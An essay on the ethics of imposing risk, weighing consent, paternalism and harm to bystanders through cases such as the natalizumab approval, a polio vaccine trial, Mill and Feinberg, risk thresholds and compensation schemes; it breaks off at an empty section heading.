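# Consent, third parties and the regulation of risk, from medicines to catastrophic technologies

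## Who takes a risk and who is exposed to it

The ethics of risk concerns when people may put themselves or others in danger. Law and everyday morality often treat the two differently. Most people will let an adult decide for herself whether to ride a motorcycle, work on a fishing boat or take a drug that has a known chance of killing her, but she needs a much better reason to expose a stranger to an equal danger. This distinction matters in drug regulation, medical research and accident law, and it becomes hard to apply when a technology could harm everyone at once.

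Natalizumab, a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis sold as Tysabri, shows how much danger a regulator will let an informed patient accept. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple 2014), a talk by a senior official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts its history. The FDA approved the drug in 2004, on evidence that it cut the yearly rate of relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo. Four months later the agency received two reports of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain disease caused by a virus that most people carry. The manufacturer suspended sales and trials and reviewed its data, which showed about three cases among 3,000 patients. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that two of the three patients died. In March 2006 patients who knew that the drug could kill them told an FDA advisory committee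 that they wanted it back. The committee agreed unanimously, and the drug returned in June under tight conditions. Prescribers had to be certified and patients enrolled, counselling had to be documented, and doctors had to obtain each patient's consent acknowledging the risk. The drug was generally limited to people whom other treatments had failed. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases of PML, and the drug was still on sale.

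The neighbour of a trial volunteer is in a different position. In 2017 researchers in Antwerp gave 30 healthy adults one of two new oral polio vaccines, each containing a live, weakened poliovirus. People who swallow such a vaccine excrete the virus for some weeks, and in rare cases the virus regains its ability to cause paralysis and spreads to other people. To limit this risk, the researchers housed the volunteers for 28 days in a sealed, purpose-built unit and captured all their waste (Van Damme, De Coster and colleagues, 2019, *The safety and immunogenicity of two novel live attenuated monovalent (serotype 2)...*). They excluded food handlers, people planning to travel to the Netherlands (where some communities refuse vaccination), and anyone who lived or worked with infants too young to be fully vaccinated or with people whose immune systems were suppressed. Twenty-eight of the 30 volunteers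 excreted the virus. With one of the vaccines, a quarter of the group kept excreting it for about 36 days or longer, so some volunteers went home still carrying it, with instructions to stay in Belgium and use chemical toilets.

Every volunteer had signed a consent form, but none of them could consent for an unvaccinated baby next door. The precautions guarded against the danger to people outside the unit. They also had other motives, since international rules already required containment of this type of poliovirus, which health authorities had declared eradicated in the wild. Volunteers do infect people outside a study. Eyal and Deeks (2019), in *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption*, introduce a report of a volunteer who passed HIV to a stable partner during a trial that paused treatment.

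### Risk, harm and consent

In everyday speech a risk is a vague possibility of harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several stricter senses. Two matter here: the probability of an unwanted event, and the expected harm, which is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. Natalizumab illustrates both. Temple's figures put the chance of PML at 13 in 1,000 for one high-risk group, patients who had antibodies to the virus, had earlier taken immune-suppressing drugs and were in their third or fourth year of treatment. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* puts the share of PML cases that are fatal at about 20%. The expected number of deaths among 1,000 such patients is therefore 1,000 × 0.013 × 0.2, or 2.6.

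That figure would be the same if the thousand people were infants living next door to a trial. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that adding up expected benefits and harms does not distinguish between a person who accepts a serious danger for some advantage and one who puts somebody else in the same danger for the same advantage. Judging the two also requires knowing who exposed whom and with what intention, what the exposed person knew, and whether that person agreed.

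Harm needs its own definition, because a person can be exposed to a risk without being harmed. On the dominant account, an act harms someone if it leaves that person's interests worse off than they would have been without it. Purshouse, in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, credits this account above all to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Earthquakes and plagues do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but Feinberg noted that harm in the usual legal sense requires a human being to invade the interest, either the person concerned or somebody else. On the counterfactual account, a patient who develops PML from natalizumab has suffered harm whether or not she consented, though her consent may affect whether someone wronged her.

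Risk imposition means acting in a way that raises someone else's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A man who drops a brick from a tall building without looking imposes a risk on anyone who might be below, even if the brick lands on empty pavement.

A participant is a person who knowingly takes part in a risky activity, such as a trial volunteer, a patient or a paying customer. A third party, or bystander, is someone whom the activity endangers but who never agreed to take part. The line between the two is not always obvious. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* proposes to count as a research subject anyone whose interests may suffer as a result of a study's interventions. Read literally, this includes a neighbour's baby whom the interventions might harm. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* argues against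 counting volunteers' sex partners as research subjects, because being studied is different from being at risk from someone else's participation in a study. The narrower usage is more helpful here, because calling the baby a participant would hide the fact that nobody was asked to consent on its behalf.

Economists use the related term externality for a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. The virus that a volunteer carries home is an externality of the volunteer's agreement with the researchers. Factory smoke is another externality, which the factory's owner and customers can ignore when they agree on a price.

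Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who has been told of, and understands, the material risks and alternatives. A patient who signs under threat, or who signs a form she cannot understand, has not consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats it chiefly as a condition of legitimacy, without which a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is impermissible even if it would benefit her. The rule has an exception for "severe jeopardy for third parties", so even the right to refuse treatment can weaken when other people are in danger.

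Paternalism is the restriction of a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* contrasts two restrictions on manufacturers. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes is paternalistic, even though it restrains manufacturers, because its purpose is to protect smokers, who consent to the danger if they have the relevant information. A rule that stops a factory from polluting the air also restrains a manufacturer, but it is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air have not consented to the pollution.

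### Four cases

Much confusion about risk comes from applying a judgement about one kind of exposure to another. Four kinds need to be judged separately, and road traffic has an everyday example of each.

| Case | Everyday example |
| --- | --- |
| Harm to an informed participant | A motorcyclist who knows the danger rides without a helmet and injures his head |
| Harm to a participant who does not understand or cannot refuse | A passenger gets into a car without knowing that its brakes are faulty; a small child has no say about the journey |
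| Harm to identifiable bystanders | A driver hits a pedestrian on the street where she lives |
| Universal risk | Exhaust from the world's vehicles warms the climate, including for people who have never owned a car |

To an observer, the passenger and the child in the car look just like people who chose to be there, but they differ from the motorcyclist in the quality of their choice. Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge raises the same issue. If there is no way to warn him, even someone who rejects most paternalism would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage.

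People exposed to a risk are "identifiable" if somebody could say beforehand, at least roughly, who they are, even without knowing their names. Examples are the partner of a trial volunteer, the residents of a street and the family in the flat below. Because the group is limited, it is possible to warn its members, ask for their consent, protect them or move the activity elsewhere. A universal risk exposes practically everyone, and no individual can avoid it by declining to take part or moving away.

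Infection can turn a danger to bystanders into a danger to everyone. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, on research that deliberately infects volunteers, describes the main risk to third parties as transmission from a volunteer to others "and potentially onwards to many more people". Researchers can identify a volunteer's partner or neighbour, but not the people at the end of a long chain of infections, who could be anyone if the organism is contagious enough.

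### Wrong, forbidden, or a matter for compensation

People who argue about a dangerous activity often treat three questions as one: whether the act is wrong, whether the state may forbid it, and who must pay if it goes badly. Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

The first question is whether the act was wrong. The philosopher Judith Thomson described a person who turns on her stove and by accident causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that it was permissible to turn on the stove and that the person ought not to have caused the death. A reply to Thomson, summarised on PhilArchive, argues that these statements cannot both be true and rejects the second. On either view, the death does not show that turning on the stove was wrong. The careless man with the brick, by contrast, acted wrongly even though he hurt nobody.

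Whether an act wrongs someone is a separate question from whether the state may forbid it. John Stuart Mill, quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), held that the state may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is never a sufficient reason. States do not follow this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they require motorcyclists to wear helmets and refuse to accept the victim's consent as a defence to certain kinds of assault. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may therefore break the law without wronging anyone. Conversely, Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, observes that current US research rules set no specific limit on the risks that a study may impose on people outside it, and do not require their consent. A study could therefore comply with those rules and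 still treat those people badly.

Whether someone owes compensation is also a separate question from whether the activity was permissible or legal. Most people think driving is permissible, and every state allows it, but a driver who injures a pedestrian may still owe her money. Endörfer argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that an outright ban on highly beneficial but risky activities is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate the people they injure can be part of a compromise. Under that compromise, the activity is allowed, but the victim should not be left to bear the loss.

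Consent can have different effects on whether a treatment wrongs the patient, whether regulators restrict it, and who should pay if it injures her. If a patient signs a consent form for natalizumab, her doctor may not wrong her by giving the infusion. Such consent did not stop the FDA from restricting who could have the drug. By signing, the patient also acknowledges the danger of PML, a rare brain infection, but this leaves open who should pay if she is injured by something the form never mentioned, such as a contaminated batch.

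### The claim to be tested

The claim at issue is that consent explains why people and regulators treat harm to an informed participant more leniently than harm to the uninformed, to bystanders or to everyone. The opening contrast between the natalizumab patients and the baby next door fits this claim but cannot establish it, because the patients had agreed to the danger and also stood to benefit from the drug. That potential benefit, rather than their consent, may explain the leniency.

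The Antwerp volunteers help to distinguish the role of consent from that of personal benefit. They were healthy and had already been vaccinated against polio by injection, so the new vaccine offered them little or no medical benefit. Two ethics boards still allowed them to swallow a live virus that no person had taken before, while the researchers went to great lengths to keep it from their neighbours. Benefit to the person at risk cannot explain why the volunteers and their neighbours were treated differently. Consent might, although the volunteers may also have faced less danger, because poliovirus is far less dangerous to a vaccinated adult than to an unvaccinated infant.

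The claim faces two challenges. First, consent in practice is often poorly informed. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, 51.5% underestimated the risk of PML after two years on natalizumab (reviewed in Smith and Langdon, 2024, *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge*). Second, almost everything anyone does puts somebody else at some risk without asking them, so a strict right to be asked would forbid driving to work or cooking dinner above a neighbour's flat. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the problem of paralysis in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*.

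## Why consent can make a dangerous choice permissible

A surgeon who operates on a capable adult without her agreement usually commits an assault, but her agreement makes the same incision ordinary medicine. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) describes this kind of consent as releasing other people from duties. Three explanations of this effect matter for risk: her life is hers to risk, she is the best judge of whether the danger is worth it, and she gets the benefit as well as the danger. People often treat these as one explanation because all three favour letting a typical patient choose, but they rest on different premises and support different conclusions when someone takes a risk for money or out of addiction.

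### Autonomy

The first argument appeals to a person's authority to govern her own life.

1. The state may use force against a competent adult only to prevent wrongful harm to other people.
2. An act does not wrong a person who has freely agreed to it.
3. So if a danger falls only on people who have freely agreed to it, exposing them to it does not wrong them, and the state may not forbid it for their sake.

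The first premise is a version of the harm principle from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill limited the principle to mentally competent adults. Other people may argue or plead with such an adult but may not compel her. Taken literally, the principle would let patients buy drugs that no regulator has approved.

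That premise protects the motorcyclist, who endangers himself, but not the doctor who infuses natalizumab and so endangers somebody else. Mill therefore extended the protected area to conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Lawyers express the same idea in the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong", which underlies the defence of assumption of risk in accident law.

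Joel Feinberg made the maxim central to *Harm to Self* (1986), a book on whether the criminal law should protect people from themselves. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (Dworkin, 2011) states Feinberg's version as the claim that conduct to which a person has fully consented cannot wrongfully harm her. The word "wrongfully" matters because a patient who develops PML has suffered harm even if nobody has wronged her. In an earlier article, *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg had attributed to Mill the stronger rule that what people freely consent to does not count as harm at all, which is implausible when the result is a brain infection.

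Feinberg held that people's lives belong to them, and that this alone entitles them to decide whether to risk their lives, even rashly. Interference is then like trespass, which violates a boundary even if it does some good. Mill said he relied on utility, not on any abstract right. Feinberg found this remarkable, given Mill's fondness for words like "sovereign", and preferred to read him as defending a right.

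### Welfare

Mill's appeal to utility leads to a different argument.

1. Whether a risk is worth running depends partly on how much the person values what she hopes to gain.
2. She usually knows this better than anyone else does, and cares more about getting the answer right.
3. So people usually fare better when they make such decisions for themselves.

Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists what a sensible person would weigh: the probability of harm, its seriousness, the probability of achieving the goal, the value of the goal to her, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. Call the first four *p*, *L*, *q* and *V*. In the simplest case, with no safer way, the expected gain exceeds the expected harm when *qV* > *pL*. Doctors can estimate *p* and *q* for natalizumab from trials and safety records, and they know whether other drugs have failed. They cannot look up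 *V*, what fewer relapses would be worth to this woman, and part of *L* is personal too. Feinberg doubted that any simple formula could settle such decisions, but this one shows how much of the decision is not medical.

Mill argued that outsiders who overrule a person's judgement about her own life must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. *A Right of Self-Termination?*, an essay on ending one's own life, adds that her judgement is partly self-fulfilling, since liking or disliking parts of her life can help make them good or bad for her.

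However, this conclusion is only usually true. Dworkin has argued that utilitarian reasoning of this kind can establish a presumption against interference but never an absolute ban on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where a patient's family and several doctors all agree that she is making a mistake, and hypothetical algorithms that reliably predict which treatments patients will later be glad to have had. If someone else does know better, the welfare argument gives no reason to defer to the patient.

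### Fairness

1. It is unfair for one person to enjoy the benefit of a dangerous activity while another bears the danger.
2. A person who takes a risk for her own sake receives the benefit and bears the danger.
3. So nobody can object to her choice on the ground of that unfairness.

Mill came close to this argument from fairness when he wrote that decisions about personal conduct should rest with "those who are to abide the consequences". But the argument answers only the objection that one person bears the danger while another gets the benefit, and consent is not among its premises. A hospital that forced natalizumab on an unwilling patient would also be giving the danger and the benefit to the same person. Fairness helps to explain why it is worse to endanger a neighbour than a patient, but not why the patient must consent first.

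### A paid volunteer and an informed addict

Suppose a company pays a healthy woman to take the first dose of a new painkiller, which cannot improve her health. If she understands what she is doing and nobody has forced her, the autonomy argument applies to her as fully as to a patient. The welfare argument is weaker because, although she knows what the money is worth to her, she knows no more than anyone else about the danger of a drug nobody has taken before.

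The fairness argument fits the volunteer worst, because she bears the danger while most of the benefit goes to the company and to future patients. Payment narrows this gap, so if fairness matters, the size of the fee does too, and a volunteer who is paid very little has a complaint even though she signed willingly. She has no complaint under the autonomy argument, because she was free to sell her services cheaply or give them away.

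In one of Feinberg's examples, a Mr Roe asks his doctor for a drug. The doctor warns that it will very likely injure him, and Roe replies that the pleasure is worth it. Suppose Roe is addicted but knows the medical facts as well as the doctor does. If he has no dependants, the choice is fair, because the pleasure and the damage are both his. It is uncertain whether autonomy protects his choice, because Feinberg thought compulsion, like ignorance, could make a choice less than fully voluntary.

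On the welfare argument, much depends on what Roe himself thinks of his habit. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes people who are mistaken by a standard within their own outlook from people who are mistaken only by someone else's. An addict who wishes he could stop is mistaken by his own standard, and his taking the drug is poor evidence that it is good for him. A convinced hedonist who would choose the same short, pleasurable life whenever he considered it calmly is mistaken, if at all, only by other people's standards.

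### What a person consents to

Feinberg distinguished between risking harm to oneself, as a smoker does by raising her chance of lung cancer, and causing it directly, as a man does by chopping off his own hand. The distinction applies equally to what people let others do to them. A natalizumab patient agrees to a small chance of PML without agreeing to have the disease, and she would refuse the infusion if PML were certain. If she falls ill, she can consistently say that she never wanted this and that nobody wronged her, because she accepted the risk.

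People who agree to an activity do not always agree to its risks. In *R v Dica* (2004), the defendant knew he had HIV when he had sex with two women who were later diagnosed with it. The trial judge directed the jury to convict him even if the women knew about his condition. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It held that consent to sex is not automatically consent to the risk of disease, and that a jury must decide whether each woman had accepted that risk. If she had, he had a defence to the charge of inflicting grievous bodily harm. LawProf's summary of the case adds that consent is no defence to the graver offence, which requires intent. An adult in England can therefore consent to the risk of catching HIV, but her consent does not excuse someone who intends to infect her.

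A person usually gives actual consent by speaking or signing, but she can also give it tacitly, as a committee member does by staying quiet when the chair asks for objections. Silence is good evidence of agreement only if she knew how others would take it and could easily have spoken up. A resident who stays after a chemical plant opens nearby has not tacitly accepted the fumes if leaving would mean losing her home.

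Hypothetical consent is a claim about what someone would agree to if asked, or if she were better informed or more reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who know they undervalue their future safety and so might agree to a law requiring them to wear seat belts. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) turned to other kinds of consent because nobody can get actual consent from everyone a large public decision affects. He described three models and conceded that the more a model could justify, the more controversial it was.

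Hypothetical consent is controversial because a person who was never asked has not exercised authority over anything, so it cannot make a risk permissible in the way that actual consent does in the autonomy argument. It may show that the risk is reasonable or in her interest, but that is a different kind of justification. Invoking it on behalf of all humanity would stretch it much further.

### Choices that affect other people

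The autonomy argument applies only to choices that affect nobody except people who have agreed to them, and very few choices are like that. A motorcyclist who crashes without a helmet may die and leave children behind, or he may survive and taxpayers may have to pay his hospital bill. Feinberg admitted that if no choices affect only consenting people, paternalism is no longer an interesting problem, because the state could defend every restriction as protecting somebody else.

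Mill accepted that people who damage themselves often hurt their families and, to a lesser degree, society. He replied by asking what the person owed, and to whom. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his children has broken a "distinct and assignable obligation", and the state may punish him for failing his children, but not for extravagance. He would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Similarly, a policeman may get drunk at home but not on duty. Mill's defence of liberty did not cover conduct that caused "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. But when someone was merely less healthy or useful to society than he might have been, Mill thought society could bear the loss for the sake of freedom.

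This works well for some cases. The polio-vaccine volunteer who goes home still excreting virus is clearly not protected, because an unvaccinated infant next door faces a definite risk. Cases involving rescuers are less clear. A mountain-rescue volunteer has agreed in advance to face danger for careless climbers, while a passer-by who dives in after a reckless swimmer chooses to do so under moral pressure that the swimmer created.

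Public insurance is the hardest case for Mill, because an actuary could calculate what helmetless riders cost the taxpayer, which makes the cost look very much like definite damage. But the state could make riders buy insurance and leave them free to ride without helmets. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson makes a similar point against Feinberg, using the example of a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. A defender of Feinberg could justify the law by the hospital bills and the distress of hunters who accidentally shoot someone. Arneson then supposes that all the walkers are insured and understand the danger, and that the hunters feel no guilt. He still finds the law sensible, and concludes that the harm to the imprudent walkers is enough to justify it, regardless of the effects on other people.

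### Soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg's own position depends on how voluntary a choice is. Under soft paternalism, the state may stop a person from harming herself only if her choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for her own good. In Mill's bridge example, stopping the man until he knows the bridge is damaged is soft paternalism, and stopping him after that is hard paternalism.

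Feinberg used other versions of Mr Roe's request to show how this would work. If Roe denies that the drug is harmful, the doctor may refuse him, because Roe would be acting on a medical mistake. If Roe says he wants the injury for its own sake, the request is so odd that the authorities may presume something has clouded his judgement, though he should have the chance to persuade an independent panel otherwise. If he wants the drug for pleasure and knowingly accepts a danger like that of smoking, the state may confront him with the facts and perhaps tax the drug, but it may not ban it. *Harm to Self* also requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver or less reversible.

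If officials treat a choice's foolishness as evidence that it was involuntary, they could override almost any choice they disliked and call it soft paternalism. As a safeguard, Feinberg had the panel ask only whether the choice was really Roe's, not whether it was wise.

Ignorance can also undermine consent. Many people with multiple sclerosis underestimate the risk of PML, so a strict test of voluntariness would invalidate a great many consents. Some philosophers reply that what matters is a fair opportunity to choose well, so a patient who ignored a clear explanation cannot blame her doctor. Doctors need informed consent to operate, but they must respect a refusal even when it is misinformed. Suppose a capable adult turns down a safe operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. Soft paternalism seems to allow the doctors to operate, but medical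 practice forbids it.

Pressure is harder to judge. A nurse might volunteer for a hazardous ward because she suspects that her contract depends on it. Dougherty observes that most work on coerced consent has dealt with people who have full information, which the nurse lacks. An extra option can itself create pressure. One argument against voluntary euthanasia is that prohibiting it protects patients from relatives who might press them to choose it.

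Arneson thinks Feinberg puts far too much weight on voluntariness. Some people are much worse at choosing than others, through no fault of their own, and they tend to be worse off already. A rule that protects every voluntary choice suits good choosers, who would rarely benefit from being stopped. He also regards an absolute right against interference as fanatical, since a small intrusion can sometimes prevent an enormous loss. These are good objections to an absolute right, but they are much weaker against a strong right that gives way when the benefit is large and the intrusion slight, as with seat belt laws.

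### Consent as evidence of benefit

A consequentialist, who judges acts and rules by their results, can go further and deny that consent has any force of its own. Mill supplied the central idea when he wrote that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". On this view, the patients who asked for natalizumab back gave the FDA evidence of what the drug was worth to them. This evidence is stronger from a patient who renews her consent with each monthly infusion than from a man who sells himself into slavery and can never withdraw his. That is part of Mill's reason for refusing to enforce the slavery contract. Arneson compares voluntary choice to a tool that works in some circumstances but that people should sometimes toss aside.

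The view explains why an addict's agreement counts for less than a patient's. It has more trouble with the Jehovah's Witnesses discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some believe they must refuse blood, but do not believe that a forced transfusion would damn them or destroy their integrity. Forcing a transfusion on a woman with these beliefs could save her life without spoiling it, even by her own standards, yet would still clearly violate informed consent. A consequentialist can reply that a firm rule against forced treatment has better results than trusting doctors to spot the exceptions. That may well be true, but the complaint surely belongs to the woman who refused, and this reply makes the wrong depend on what happens to other patients.

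The disagreement matters even more for bystanders. If consent is only evidence that a person will benefit, someone who could show by other means that a neighbour would gain on balance might be justified in exposing her to the danger without her consent. But if consent is an exercise of authority, other people have a duty not to endanger her unless she releases them from it or they have some other justification.

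## When people may be put at risk without being asked

In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith considers a man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, so he does her no harm, and she may never find out. Yet he has surely wronged her, and a witness could justifiably have used force to stop him. Smith uses the case to introduce the attractive idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

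Toasters occasionally start fires, so a man making toast exposes his neighbour to some chance of dying in a fire, perhaps one in billions, without asking her. If she had an absolute right not to be put at risk without her consent, she could stop him from making toast, and he could veto her plans in the same way. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result of such mutual vetoes a "society of stalemates". This is the problem of paralysis that Hayenhjelm and Wolff described. *The Paralysis Argument* extends it to the distant future, arguing that everyday actions have major consequences that nobody can foresee, so a strict rule against doing harm would imply that people should do as little as possible.

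A veto would also restrict its holders considerably, because everyone who could forbid other people's risks would need permission for her own. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore holds that people have both a right that others not endanger them without sufficient reason and a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. It is hard to say what counts as a sufficient reason when nobody has consented.

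Suppose a company wants to fly cargo planes over a region where ten million people live. Parts sometimes fall off however well the company maintains the planes, and the flights give each resident a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. The expected number of deaths is therefore ten, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. In return, cheaper deliveries save each resident $20. If $10 is fair pay for running this risk, which values each expected death at $10 million, each resident gains $10 on balance. But the company has not asked any of them, and if each had a veto, one refusal would ground the planes.

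### Whether risk alone wrongs anyone

One quick way to avoid paralysis would be to deny that people have any right against being put at risk. On this view, the man with the revolver is wicked, but he wrongs the sleeper only if the gun goes off.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry supplied part of the case for this, though he did not accept the conclusion. Steigleder explains Perry's argument with the example of workers who breathe a toxin that will make a quarter of them seriously ill. Those who fall ill have some trait that makes them vulnerable, and each worker either has it or lacks it. The 25% risk assigned to each worker describes other people's ignorance about him and does not affect what happens in his lungs. Perry concluded that a risk is not itself a harm. But he thought people also have an interest in the security of their basic interests, and that a right can protect this further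 interest even when no harm follows.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek gives a different reason for objecting to risk alone. He compares risk to a trap hidden in a field, which takes away the option of walking safely over that spot even if nobody steps on it. A drunk driver likewise takes away nearby motorists' option of changing lanes safely, whether or not they notice him. Oberdiek concludes that risk can diminish people's autonomy by narrowing their safe options, even when they suffer no physical harm and feel no fear.

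Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for the online law journal Jotwell in 2018, doubts that lost options are the real problem. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of her choices more dangerous than any other, but she still has a serious complaint. Simons also compares two threats to someone sitting in a chair. A gun will kill him only if he stays still, and a contraption will kill him only if he moves. The contraption closes off far more options, but the gun is clearly worse if he plans to stay still.

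These cases count against Oberdiek's explanation more than his conclusion. The patient with the sponge has a complaint before any bleeding starts, and the natural explanation is that she might die. If so, the strength of a complaint about risk should depend on how likely and how bad the harm is, and other considerations might outweigh a very weak one.

### A threshold for small risks

Under the simplest limit, people have a right against risks above a numerical threshold, and smaller risks do not count. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for risks of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the cargo flights infringe nobody's rights.

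Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw a difficulty for any theory that takes rights seriously. Under such a theory, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, however little she misses it. If there is no minimum size for harms, there are no obvious grounds for setting a minimum probability. A legislator can reasonably reply that the law often needs a somewhat arbitrary line, such as a speed limit, but this does not explain why a person should have a right against a risk of 1 in 99,000 and not against a risk of 1 in 100,000.

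Small risks also add up. A thousand activities that each carried a one-in-a-million chance of death would together give a resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance, although every operator could truthfully claim to have stayed below the threshold. Officials could not always check such claims. Hansson points out that population studies can reliably detect only increases in a disease of about 10% or more. Since the lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease is around 10%, a pollutant could add an undetectable 1 in 100 chance of death, a thousand times the threshold of 1 in 100,000.

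A threshold can even reward people for spreading danger among more people. In a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving her a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, giving each a one-in-a-million chance. With a threshold between those figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's rights, even though dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

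Smith thinks the mistake is to measure risk only by probability. Suppose the man with the revolver first picks it at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is now 1 in 600,000, which is below many thresholds, but it would still be wrong for the man to pull the trigger for fun. McCarthy suggested that this is wrong because the man intends to impose a risk. To test this, Smith supposes that the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him toast if he will pull the trigger. The man now wants only the toast, but pulling the trigger to get it is hardly better than doing it for fun.

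Smith proposes that people have a right against harm that would be a *normal* result of someone's action, meaning a result that would need no special explanation. The bullet had to be in some chamber, so its being in that one would need no special explanation. A death from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring and a neighbour who slept through the alarm. This test separates the two cases better than any numerical threshold does.

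However, Smith's account has a troubling implication when an abnormal accident is almost certain to happen somewhere in a large population. If fences and trespass laws normally kept people away from the river, dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights under this account, even if the chance that somebody is harmed is still 63%. The same may be true of the cargo flights, even though they will almost certainly kill someone, because each falling part needs an explanation, such as a crack that an inspector missed. Smith accepts that anyone who objects to dumping the chemical in the river in all circumstances must appeal to something besides a right against risk.

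### Paying for the risk

McCarthy abandons the threshold and says that every risk infringes a right, however small the risk. This doesn't forbid all risky actions, because he denies that infringing a right is always wrong. A good enough reason can justify a risk, just as a man who will die without a drug may take it from someone else's large supply if he has no time to ask. Smith replies that this makes rights too weak, since a right is hardly a right if somebody's wish for toast instead of bread can override it.

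Nozick would permit some risky activities on condition that those who carry them out compensate the people they affect. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes his test of full compensation, under which the payment must leave a person no worse off than if the act had never taken place. Nozick also thought that if the state forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he might hurt somebody, the people whom the ban protects owe him compensation for the disadvantage.

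The timing of compensation matters a great deal. In Endörfer's example, taken from Rahul Kumar, an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies, lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people face the same one-in-a-million risk, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person it injures, or it could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing more. The two schemes have the same expected value for each person, but it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already been compensated with 50 cents.

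Death makes the problem worse because no later payment can compensate the person who has died. The cargo company could pay the families of the ten people it expects to kill, as strict liability sometimes requires even of careful operators, but the dead would still be worse off. Compensation in advance is possible, and the cheaper deliveries already provide it, since $20 is more than the $10 that would be fair pay for the risk. This is less practical for everyday activities. If people had to pay every neighbour a tiny fraction of a cent before making toast, they would stop making it, and the problem of paralysis would return. Pooling the payments through taxes or compulsory insurance would help, though it would greatly weaken the link between the person who creates a risk and the person who bears it.

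There is also a moral objection to letting anyone impose risk as long as they pay for it. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at people's legs and compensates his victims in full. He is clearly doing wrong, because he uses other people's bodies without their permission, and paying them does not change that. A defender of Nozick can answer that the gunman could have asked first, whereas the cargo company cannot realistically negotiate with ten million people. If its flights are valuable, paying a fair price may be the closest it can get to asking. This is a reasonable reply, but somebody other than the residents still has to set the price.

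### A fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger each other, but most of them gain from an arrangement that lets them all drive. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, bases his account on such exchanges of risk. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

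The first version of the cargo flights could meet this standard. Every resident bears the same risk and receives the same saving, and for each of them the saving outweighs the risk. If the planes always flew over the poorest district while the whole region got the cheap deliveries, people in that district might still gain on balance, but the system would not be equitable.

Jeb is a difficult case for Hansson because he gets nothing from air travel. If a practice had to benefit every person it endangers, a few people with unusual ways of life could stop almost any practice. Oberdiek's reply, which Simons discusses in Jotwell, is to consider all activities with a similar profile of risks and benefits, rather than aviation alone. Jeb does not fly, but he presumably does other things that slightly endanger his neighbours, so he benefits from a general permission to impose such risks.

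Simons finds this promising but suspects that it tacitly allows other people's gains to offset one person's losses. Whether it does depends on how the wider system treats Jeb. If he imposes comparable risks on others and benefits from being free to do so, the exchange is genuine. If he mostly bears risks that other people create, describing the system more broadly only hides his loss.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

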